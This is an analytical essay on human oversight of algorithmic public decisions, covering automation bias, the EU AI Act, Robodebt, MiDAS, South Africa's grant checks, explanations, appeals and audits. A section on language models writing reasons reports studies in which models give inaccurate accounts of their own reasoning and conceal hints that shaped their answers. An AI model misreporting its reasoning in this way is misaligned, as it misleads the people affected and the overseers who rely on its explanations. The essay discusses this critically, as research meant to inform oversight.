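The third experiment, with public officials, found no such selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the officials had become more alert to discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not establish it, and few agencies would want to rely on a scandal to keep their staff fair. The results still show why testing the software for bias is not enough. Worledge and colleagues found that their assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when they replaced defendants' names with names associated with different races and sexes, but they did not run the same test on the students.

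### Why a quota of overrides would fail

A very low override rate can be a sign of rubber-stamping, so an agency might respond by demanding more overrides. Some official guidance encourages this. According to Green, several documents say that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

Suppose the housing agency orders its officials to override 5 per cent of the 10,000 recommended refusals. If they have no time to read the files and choose 500 at random, they will correct about 30 of the 600 wrong refusals and award the supplement to about 470 people who don't qualify. The officials will look far more independent, but the number of mistakes will rise from 600 to about 1,040, made up of 570 wrong refusals and 470 wrong awards.

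Some of those mistakes are worse than others. If a wrong refusal does *k* times as much harm as a wrong award, and an override has probability *p* of being right, then overriding helps on average when *pk* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(*k* + 1). More than half of the overrides must be right if the two mistakes are equally bad, and more than a fifth if a wrong refusal is four times as bad. Only 6 per cent of the random overrides are right, which is too few in either case.

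Whether an agency should prefer people or a tool can also depend on how much worse one mistake is than the other. In the Wisconsin data, the evidence on missed court dates favoured the judge over the score alone if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive.

### What the EU's Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act is more specific than most of the policies Green reviewed. Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

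- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police, migration and border authorities.

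These are mostly conditions that make judgement possible. The official who refused the warehouse worker might have met nearly all of them, because he could have opened the payslips and reversed the recommendation. Article 14 does not set the share of mistakes he must catch, and an official can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. The word "effectively" could let a regulator ask for proof that oversight works, but this is untested because the duties have not yet begun. Green, writing about the 2021 draft, complained that neither it nor any other policy he reviewed required testing people and the algorithm together before launch.

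### Designing the official's task

An agency can ask officials to reach their own view before they see the advice. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. At the housing agency, an official who had read the worker's payslips and entered an income of $5,700 would then have seen $6,600 on the next screen, and would probably have looked for the source of the $900 difference. His first figure would also stay in the log, so an auditor could see when he had changed it after seeing the software's. But he would have had to do the whole job himself, which removes most of the time saved. The agency could use the practice only for claims near the income limit, plus a random selection of others so that officials keep up their skills.

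A cheaper option is to change what the official sees. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers as well as its guess. When the guess was wrong, they were more accurate than participants who did not see the arguments. This finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but the difference was larger in the experiment on illegal content. When the AI was wrong, people with conventional explanations chose the correct provision in 46 per cent of trials. People with "evaluative" assistance, which typically sets out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one answer, did so in 74 per cent. Each group had 150 such trials.

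The official deciding the worker's case might have seen "Total payments exceed the limit" beside "One payment of $900 is marked as arrears", instead of "Recommend refusal". But if the model misses the word "arrears", the screen will omit the case for the worker and still look balanced. Links to the original documents help, because the official can read the text around the highlighted passage.

Showing uncertainty has a similar limit, because it can alert officials to a hard case but not to a wrong rule that the system applies consistently. If the model gave an 80 per cent probability that the $900 was wages, displaying that number would give the official a reason to open the payslip. But if the specification wrongly told the software to add up every payment, it would do so without reporting any uncertainty. There is also less evidence that showing uncertainty improves officials' decisions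 than there is for deciding first or seeing both sides.

None of this helps an official who has no time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on automated advice. In Los Angeles, research assistants took about 14 minutes to check a case properly. If the court spent that long on each of its roughly 30,000 requests a year, instead of four minutes, it would need about 5,000 more hours, or three more full-time staff, though experienced attorneys might need less time. That would not be an absurd expense for the largest trial court in the United States to avoid wrongful debt judgments.

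Using the assistant is another way to find the time. In the study, students took an average of nearly six minutes per case without it and a little over four with it, which is close to what the court allows now. But a manager who sees faster reviews may assign more cases. An agency that wants officials to judge therefore needs to limit caseloads based on how long a careful check takes, and should not raise the limit every time the software gets faster.

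To test officials' attention, an agency can plant errors. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The housing agency could put 100 invented claims with wrong recommendations into officials' queues over a year. If officials caught ten, the agency could estimate that they catch between about 5 and 18 per cent of such mistakes. The planted errors have to be as plausible as real ones, because people find it much harder to spot an answer that is almost right. The agency should also plant correct recommendations in claims that look odd, or officials will learn to pass the test by overriding anything unusual. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will concentrate on recognising the test claims.

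Training helps, but its content matters. In Pakistan, judges with specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those who took only the general course. They also shifted towards summarising and improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk and checking takes longer. That shift is encouraging, although greater use doesn't in itself show better judgement. Green notes that training can reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

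Many American judges have had no such training. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that over 60 per cent of federal judges in a recent survey had used an AI tool in their work at least once, and 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 45 per cent of judges in the same survey said court administrators had not provided any AI training. Three-quarters of the judges who were offered training attended it, so reluctance does not seem to be the main obstacle.

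Finally, officials need to be able to disagree with the AI without facing extra hurdles. Requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides favours agreement, but it may also discourage careless overrides, and it need not suppress good ones. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used such a rule with its child-welfare risk score, and staff still overrode many of the score's errors. A fairer rule would require a one-sentence reason whether officials agree or disagree. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also reports that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. That effect should be most useful if officials must answer for approvals as well as overrides.

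Protection also has to cover staff who object to the system itself. An official who notices the same mistake in twenty files can override twenty refusals, but only the system owner can change the specification. Colleen Taylor warned her superiors about Robodebt, but they continued the scheme. An agency could require the system owner to answer such warnings in writing within a fixed time and send a copy to the auditor. It could also exclude the hours an official spends reporting a problem from their productivity figures. Little experimental evidence supports these rules, but they cost almost nothing and would have made the warnings about Robodebt harder to ignore.

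### Testing the tool and its users together

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, so that the choice of measures does not depend on each agency's good intentions. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to publish a written case for it. The agency would have to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a ban on facial recognition by police, and consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The software could do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, but people should decide without it when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable.

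In the cases between these extremes, Green would keep decisions with people unless experiments show that the algorithm improves them. Developers would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then test the officials who would use the tool. If the results were good, an elected body or a public consultation would still have to approve the plan, and the agency would have to monitor the tool after launch. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Green's process would make it harder for an agency head to blame the signing official, because the agency head would have had to vouch for the official's ability to catch mistakes.

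One objection is that this could keep useful tools out of government for years. Green's default is the existing human process, which nobody has had to prove safe. Requiring evidence only for new systems can keep a bad process in place as easily as it blocks bad software. In Los Angeles, the existing process may produce more than a thousand wrong default judgments a year. If an assistant would prevent a quarter of them, a two-year approval process would leave about 500 people with judgments they could have avoided.

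Public approval may add delay but little scrutiny, since a council could approve a long report as carelessly as an official approves a refusal. Green accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to get strong public participation in such decisions.

The objection is stronger against a long approval process than against a required test, because tests can be fairly quick. The Los Angeles researchers paid 66 students $100 each for a four-hour session, or $6,600 in total, though building the assistant and checking the cases by hand must have cost much more. Pakistan's courts tested JudgeGPT while introducing it. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, to compare judges alone, the score alone, and judges who see the score. Courts are among the more cautious public bodies, so if they can run trials like these, a housing agency probably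 can too.

A reasonable version of Green's rule would let an agency start with a limited trial, keep every claimant's right of appeal, and require good results before wider use. It would compare officials who have the tool with officials who don't, rather than with a perfect standard. The housing agency could give half its officials the recommendations for three months while the other half decided without them, then have experienced staff recheck a sample of decisions from both groups without knowing which group made each one. If the officials with recommendations made more mistakes, the agency would have to improve the software, the screen or the caseload before going further, even if a human had signed every letter.

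## Giving notice, reasons and a hearing

Officials will miss some mistakes, however well an agency designs their work. The person who receives the decision may notice these because she knows her own circumstances, as the warehouse worker knows that the $900 was back pay. To get a mistake corrected, she has to hear about the decision in time, find out what it was based on, and explain her side to someone with the power to change it.

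### Learning that AI was used

In 2022 two refugees in Canada challenged a decision to take away their status. The government had produced photographs to show that they were Kenyans who had entered the country under other names, not Somalis as they had claimed. Nobody told them how the government had matched the pictures. They suspected facial recognition software, which is known to be unreliable for Black women. The Federal Court overturned the decision in *Barre v Canada*, mainly because the decision-maker had given inadequate reasons for refusing to look into their objection, according to the legal scholar Paul Daly's article *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (Administrative Law Matters, 2023).

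The refugees could guess because they had seen the photographs, but the warehouse worker's letter gives her no clue. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but only from December 2027. Canada's federal government already has a directive on automated decisions. As Daly described it in 2023, the directive requires a notice on the programme's website for decisions with a larger impact, and a "meaningful explanation" with any refusal at the higher levels. It has no penalties for agencies that ignore it. Daly also notes that a scheme like Robodebt might have escaped the stricter requirements, because the agency could have classified its debts as reversible.

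Knowing that AI was involved does not help much by itself. If every letter from the housing agency ends with "We may use AI to process your claim", the worker learns nothing about how hers was handled. She would learn far more from "Software added up your payments, and an official approved the result without opening your payslips." Few agencies would volunteer this, but her right to further safeguards may depend on whether the official opened the payslips.

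### Michigan's notices

A notice also has to reach the person and specify what she is accused of doing. Notices from Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, often did neither. When the system flagged a claim, it sent a questionnaire, in many cases to an online account the person had stopped checking once the benefits ended. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that a federal appeals court partly allowed to proceed in 2019, people had ten days to reply. The questionnaire asked whether they had deliberately given false information, but did not identify the information the agency doubted. If they didn't answer in time, the system found by default that they had committed fraud. Many discovered this only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, long after the thirty days for an appeal had passed.

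The claimants also alleged that the software spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. Someone who had worked for six weeks and then truthfully claimed benefits for the next seven would appear to have hidden earnings. She could have cleared this up with one payslip if the agency had told her what the discrepancy was.

The 93 per cent error rate that Ng reports comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. The full review covered 40,195 such findings and judged 85 per cent of them wrong. It also covered 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and judged 44 per cent of those wrong. Across both groups, about 44,000 findings were wrong. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the lower error rate does not prove that staff prevented mistakes.

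In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that the claimants had sued too late, counting from the date of its notices. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit ran from the date the state took their money. In 2022 it held that they could seek damages for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. That October, nine years after MiDAS started, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

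### Which reasons suffice

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts from what people need explanations for. She calls it *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to those who decide and to pursue them within an institution. A claimant who knows the rules can plan ahead, for instance by asking her employer to pay the arrears separately and label them. If she also knows how the agency applied the rules to her, she can hold it to account. In outline, the argument runs:

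1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy within powerful institutions that they cannot easily avoid.
2. They cannot advocate for themselves without explanations of the institution's rules and of how those rules led to their own result.
3. Giving such explanations does not usually place an unreasonable burden on others.
4. Therefore people have a right to them.

Even if a regulator tested the system on everyone's behalf, claimants would still need to understand it, as the second premise says, because the regulator does not know facts such as that the warehouse worker's $900 was back pay. The third premise is easier to dispute. Vredenburgh wants explanations that state the rules and what justifies them, and an agency can easily give these when it applies an income limit. But if a fraud score combines hundreds of weak correlations, there may be no rule that a claimant could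 use. The agency would then have to replace the score with something simpler and perhaps less accurate, or use it only to choose which claims to investigate and base any refusal on what the investigator finds.

The warehouse worker's letter could contain several kinds of explanation, and most of them would not help her much.

| What the letter contains | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Your income exceeds the limit." | Guess. She earned $5,700 and may assume that she misunderstood the limit |
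| "Our AI system considered your employment, earnings and household." | Object to AI, but not point to a mistake |
| The software's source code | Find the instruction to add up every payment, if she can pay an expert |
| "You would have qualified if your income had been $601 lower." | Work out that the agency counted $6,600 and look for the extra $900 |
| "We counted $5,700 in wages and $900 marked 'arrears'. One-off payments do not count as income." | See the mistake immediately |

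An official who had to write the last version would probably notice the contradiction before sending it, so specific reasons also help people who would never have appealed.

EU law requires something close to the last version when a decision is automated. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court hearing her case doubted this, because the score the firm had disclosed to her indicated very good credit. A court-appointed expert said the firm should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores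 from the months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had applied the formula consistently.

The Court of Justice of the European Union required less mathematical detail than that. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The firm might explain how far different data would have changed the result. Merely sending her an algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, and heise online's *ECJ* notes that the firm does not necessarily have to disclose the algorithm. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much CK may see. Austria cannot keep its rule that generally put trade secrets ahead of access to this information.

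An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is useful for planning, but it can hide a mistake in the rule. Telling the worker "You would have qualified if your income had been $601 lower" is accurate, but it suggests that she earned too much. The ruling's requirement to describe what the firm actually did is more valuable because it excludes an account that is merely plausible. CK won a final decision from an Austrian court in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the firm had to tell her.

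Her right depends on the decision being automated in the GDPR's sense. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The housing agency would probably have to answer such a request from the worker. But she has to know that she can ask, and EU or national law can make exceptions. The agency might also reply only that the system recommended refusal because of her income and that an official agreed. The courts could prevent this by reading "meaningful" as they did in CK's case. Claimants may have to wait until December 2027 to use Article 86, because although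 it is outside the chapter of the Act that legislators postponed, it relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Caputo warns that a language model's plausible explanation may not reflect what led to the output, and several experiments support this. Models are still tempting to use for explanations because they can produce a specific, courteous letter for every claimant.

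In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked new ones. The models chose A more often and justified their choices with arguments about the content of the question. Of 426 explanations that supported these biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each question included a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

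Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. That method also gives 95, but the model had not used it.

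Some evidence is more encouraging. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used it. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the exact percentages are out of date. But a model's account of how it reached an answer may still be inaccurate, which is a reason to check it before accepting it.

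Suppose the worker's file contains an old note that reads "possible fraud, not proven", and the note makes the model more likely to refuse her. The letter could discuss her income in detail and never mention the note. Her lawyer would then dispute the wrong issue, and the agency might refuse her again even if the lawyer won on income. A letter written after the decision is even less reliable than reasoning written before it, because the model may have only the result and an instruction to justify it.

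The agency can avoid much of this by adding up the payments with ordinary code and using the model only to turn the logged figures into readable sentences. An official can also make the drafted reasons genuine by reading the payslips, applying the statute and deciding that the reasons are correct. They then become the grounds of his decision, whatever influenced the model.

### Why few appeals prove little

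In this example, the agency's officials sign 540 wrong refusals a year. Of the people wrongly refused, 54 appeal and 36 win. The other 18 lose because they threw away their payslips, missed the deadline or did not know that back pay should not count. That leaves 504 of the 540 wrong refusals in place, or 93 per cent.

The agency's annual report could make this look like a success. It issued 9,940 refusals and had to reverse 36 of them, or 0.36 per cent. The true error rate was 5.4 per cent, which is 15 times as high. The relationship is simple:

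share of refusals reversed = error rate × share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of those who win

For the agency, this gives a reversal figure of 5.4% × 10% × 67%, or about 0.36 per cent. That figure alone cannot show how often the system is wrong. A system that was wrong in 0.36 per cent of cases would produce it if everyone wronged appealed and won, and so would a system that was wrong in 36 per cent of cases if only one wronged person in a hundred appealed and won.

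The success rate among people who appeal is no better a guide. Two-thirds of the agency's wrongly refused appellants win, but if 200 correctly refused people also appeal and lose, the overall success rate falls to 14 per cent, even though the system's accuracy has not changed.

A better letter would help. If it led 40 per cent of those wrongly refused to appeal, instead of 10 per cent, and they won at the same rate, 144 people would get their money but nearly 400 still would not. People who are ill, ashamed, busy or afraid of the agency may not appeal however clear the letter is, and they are often the people who most need the benefit.

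### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

The appeal process South Africa built for its Social Relief of Distress grant could correct very little. Since 2020 the grant has paid a monthly sum, now R370 (about $23), to working-age adults with almost no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes the grant as the country's first large grant programme to be fully digital. Software checked applicants' names against government databases and queried their banks about how much money had come in. Anyone whose account received more than R624 in a month was refused, even if the money was a loan or belonged to somebody else.

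An applicant could appeal online within 90 days, but the rules barred evidence she had not supplied at the start. The application form had no place to upload additional information, so someone whose cousin had paid R700 into her account for safekeeping could never prove it.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court with testimonies from 79 people, according to the Daily Maverick (2026). The department called the bank check one of its "most effective and accurate" tools. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, decided in January 2025, High Court judge Twala (2025) declared much of the process unconstitutional. He struck down online-only applications, the database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence. He also held that "income" means money a person receives regularly, so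 one-off payments do not count, which is the rule the invented housing agency got wrong.

Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people remained on them long after leaving a job or a course. The government replied that applicants could correct their own entries, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the state. The government also conceded that the appeal was too narrow and suggested that a wider appeal would deal with the mistakes. Twala thought this inadequate for people who would have to wait for the appeal without money for food.

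It is much harder to establish how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, but the government also lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350 that month, so the checks cannot account for the whole drop. The campaigners cited a 2021 research paper suggesting that the system rejected 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. That estimate depended on how old the unemployment data were, and Twala recorded it as the campaigners' submission without adopting it as a finding. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports campaigners' estimate that about 14 per cent of eligible people cannot apply because they have no internet access. The figures for refusals and appeals do not include these people.

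The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the campaigners' lawyer said that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent of them fail, which he called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The figure alone is ambiguous, because an accurate system would also reject most appeals. But an appeal process that consults the same databases and accepts no new evidence will reject nearly everyone whether or not the first decision was right, so the government cannot use the figure to show that its system is accurate.

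On 25 November 2026 Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported that the government had extended the grant, which about eight million people receive, to March 2028, and that the court's judgment was still reserved. Twala's reasoning is therefore open to revision, especially his finding that the government designed the checks to save money. His criticism of the ban on new evidence seems safer, because the government has largely accepted it.

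### Whether people find the process fair

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked participants to rate the fairness of imagined cases before human and AI judges. The cases varied in whether the judge held a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Participants generally rated the human judges as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision, and in some comparisons it disappeared. They preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that the litigant could have her say before an AI.

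Other studies find that the answer depends on the task. Min Kyung Lee reported in 2018 that people considered an algorithm as fair as a manager for scheduling shifts, but less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. In a 2020 survey of 958 Dutch adults by Theo Araujo and colleagues, people often rated high-stakes automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Both studies predate today's widely used chatbots, so attitudes may have changed. Participants also judged invented situations, and someone who has just lost her housing supplement may feel differently.

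Even from reliable results of this kind, an agency would learn only what people accept. Legitimacy also depends on whether the agency has the power it claims, whether its reasons are true and whether someone can correct it, which participants in these experiments usually cannot check. In a 2020 experiment by Ruotong Wang and colleagues, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was badly biased against particular groups. A small study by Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted an app about as much with explanations that contained no real information as with explanations that did.

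An agency that wanted satisfied claimants could take advantage of this. Suppose the housing agency replaces its curt letter with a warm, detailed but wrong one, and it convinces half of the 54 people who would have appealed. At the same success rate, 18 people win instead of 36, and 522 wrong refusals stand instead of 504. Claimants would rate the process as fairer in surveys, and the annual report would show fewer reversals.

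A claimant may leave a careful hearing convinced that the tribunal cheated her, even though it applied the statute correctly. Her dissatisfaction is a reason to explain the result better, but it does not make the result unlawful. Public acceptance still matters, because people who think an appeal is a sham will not lodge one.

### The price of a hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped someone's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It said that courts deciding whether to require an extra safeguard should weigh what the person stood to lose, how likely a mistake was, how much the safeguard would reduce that risk, and what it would cost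 the government.

If a full hearing took three hours of staff time, the housing agency would need about 30,000 hours, or roughly 18 full-time officials, to hold one before each of its 9,940 refusals. Even if the hearings caught all 540 mistakes, each correction would take about 55 hours. The agency could instead send every claimant a list of the payments it plans to count and ask whether any are wrong. If 2,000 people replied, including half of the 540, and each reply took 15 minutes to check, the agency would correct 270 mistakes in 500 hours, or less than two hours each. It would still have to let everyone else appeal, and it could not treat silence as agreement, which is what Michigan did.

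Lawyers for the South African state argued in August 2026 that staff could never replace a system that reaches 15 million people a month. This is a good argument for automating payments and straightforward approvals, but a weaker one against human review of disputed refusals. If there really are a million appeals a month, spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,200 full-time staff. At an assumed R30,000 a month each, they would cost about R430 million a year, or a little over 1 per cent of what the grant pays out. Ten minutes is long enough to read a bank statement and a note explaining a deposit, though not to hold a hearing. The Institute for Economic Justice suggests in GroundUp's *Can the SRD grant court order be implemented?* that the agency could assess people's means as it already does for other grants, instead of trying to interpret their deposits every month.

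Most of the expense in the South African dispute comes from paying people who qualify. The Treasury's lawyer estimated that the wider changes campaigners want, including larger grants, would cost R93 billion to R109 billion. A government that cannot afford to pay everyone who is eligible can ask parliament for stricter rules and defend them in public. If it instead keeps the rules and relies on faulty checks to limit the number of recipients, it is also choosing who goes without, but no legislature has approved that choice.

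The kind of hearing should depend on the disagreement. An official can settle the arrears question from a payslip in five minutes, and the worker need not attend. If the agency claims that her former partner still lives with her, somebody has to listen to both of them and decide whom to believe. Written forms do this poorly, particularly for people who find writing difficult. Handling simple corrections on paper would leave the agency more time for hearings where it must judge what people say.

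## Checking the whole system and the rules it applies

A successful appeal gets the warehouse worker her money, but the tribunal has seen only her file and cannot tell whether the agency made the same mistake in hundreds of others. Some patterns do not show in any single file. According to Ng, some American adjudicators approve 3 per cent of the claims they decide and others approve 88 per cent, which immigration researchers call "refugee roulette". A refusal from the strictest adjudicator might still give respectable reasons. Software can treat people unequally in the same hidden way. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) warns that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to appear.

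### A blind audit of 400 refusals

The housing agency's auditor can look for the pattern herself. She draws 400 of the year's 9,940 refusals at random from the full list, not from the appeals or from files the agency offers her. She mixes them with 400 awards and removes the system's recommendation, the official's decision and the letter from every file. Experienced staff then decide all 800 claims from the remaining documents, without knowing what the agency decided. The audit is blind in this way because staff who knew the agency's decision might look for grounds to agree with it.

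They conclude that 22 of the 400 refused claimants qualified, which is 5.5 per cent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such estimates vary, where *p* is the share of errors and *n* is the number of files:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.055 × 0.945/400) ≈ 0.0114

In about 95 per cent of samples, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, here about 2.2 percentage points. The auditor can therefore report a range of roughly 3.3 to 7.7 per cent, or about 330 to 770 of the 9,940 people refused. To halve that margin, she would need to sample four times as many refusals.

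The auditor's range is wide but precise enough to act on. Even its low end is nine times the 36 reversals on appeal mentioned in the agency's annual report. At twenty minutes a file, the audit takes about 270 hours.

The 22 files are more useful than the percentage. Suppose 80 of the 400 refused claimants had changed jobs or hours during the three months, and 16 of the errors are in their files. The error rate is then 20 per cent for people with changing pay and under 2 per cent for everyone else. An auditor who reads the 16 files will soon notice the back pay.

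A sample of decided claims leaves out people who gave up before applying. If a payslip never reached the file, the checkers will probably agree with the refusal. They may also misread the statute in the same way as the agency. An audit of Robodebt that checked only the arithmetic would have found that the computer averaged people's income correctly, but it was for a court to decide whether the law allowed averaging.

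### Who can demand the files

Someone outside the agency needs the power to choose the sample. Caputo wants agencies to have their own audit units, but warns that these may share the blind spots of the colleagues they examine. He would add the Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general, who investigate agencies more independently, and a central office for the systems that affect people most. All of them would need more technical staff.

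Britain has many regulators with some responsibility for AI, but none coordinates the others, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In another lecture, Sales expects judicial review to fill some of the gaps between them. But Tomlinson and Thomas point out in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government* that there have been very few judgments so far, so public bodies may keep introducing systems that they later discover are unlawful.

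Judicial review is also poorly suited to this work. The court usually decides on written evidence, seldom orders the government to disclose documents, and rarely hears experts questioned. Sales thinks judges will have to relax these practices. He also asks whether a claimant must prove that the entire system is flawed. The warehouse worker could prove that the agency miscounted her back pay, but she could not establish the system's error rate without something like the auditor's report.

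### The duty to inquire

Under English law, a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This rule might require an agency to find out the error rate for itself. Lord Diplock set it out in a 1976 case about Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensives because he doubted that it could select pupils in time, as teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

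This duty gives judges limited power. As Samiul Huq explains, later cases leave it mainly to the public body to decide how much to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because a further check would have been sensible. This means the missing information must be so important that the decision was irrational without it. Claimants do sometimes win on this ground, and *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* lists successes in planning, homelessness, tax and the housing of asylum seekers.

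Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that judges can reach the same result under the existing test. He argues that an agency that relies heavily on a system's recommendations has to inquire into the system as well as the claimant, because information about the system's reliability becomes central to the decision and it may be irrational to decide without it.

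They would disagree about an agency that made a mediocre effort. Suppose the housing agency had tested its software on 100 invented claims, none of which included back pay. A judge applying the ordinary standard might say that testing was for the agency to decide and that it had done some. Under Craig's standard, the judge would ask whether those tests were good enough for a system that refuses 10,000 people a year. A claimant could use Huq's answer immediately, but it depends on judges agreeing that reliability is central. Sales gives that view some support in a lecture, which is not binding, where he says that courts should examine whether the official considered the system's accuracy in live use.

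A closer precedent comes from equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the court found that the legal framework was insufficient, the privacy assessment was deficient and the police had not met their equality duty. The police had never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for some races or for women. In 2026 a court upheld police use of facial recognition because clear safeguards now governed it, as New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reports.

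The Home Office's two asylum tools, one that summarises interviews and one that searches for policy information, could test Huq's argument. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published by the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, concludes that the department has not adequately assessed how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate. The department would probably dispute this, but a judge could decide the point by asking to see the assessments.

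### Deferring to an audit

Caputo proposes that American judges, who have traditionally deferred to an agency's expertise, defer to the audit instead. If an agency documented its system in the dossier he recommends, tested and monitored it, and got independent confirmation that it met a set standard, a court would presume that the technical side of the agency's decisions was reasonable. Judges would be more sceptical of an agency that had done none of this. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not by saying only that AI is untrustworthy.

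The presumption would give agencies a good reason to pay for testing, and judges can check whether an agency ran the right tests even if they couldn't run those tests themselves. It should not protect the housing agency's treatment of back pay, because what counts as income is a legal question. It would have more effect on the fraud score. Suppose an audit finds the score equally accurate for men and women but does not look at disability. To overcome the presumption, a disabled claimant would need evidence about other disabled claimants, which only the agency has, even though the audit gave no reason to presume the score was accurate for them.

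The larger danger is that audits become a formality. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Many of the others may have broken no rule, because employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool. That discretion is part of the problem. A public agency that picks its own auditor, supplies the files and chooses what to measure could get a favourable report about almost anything.

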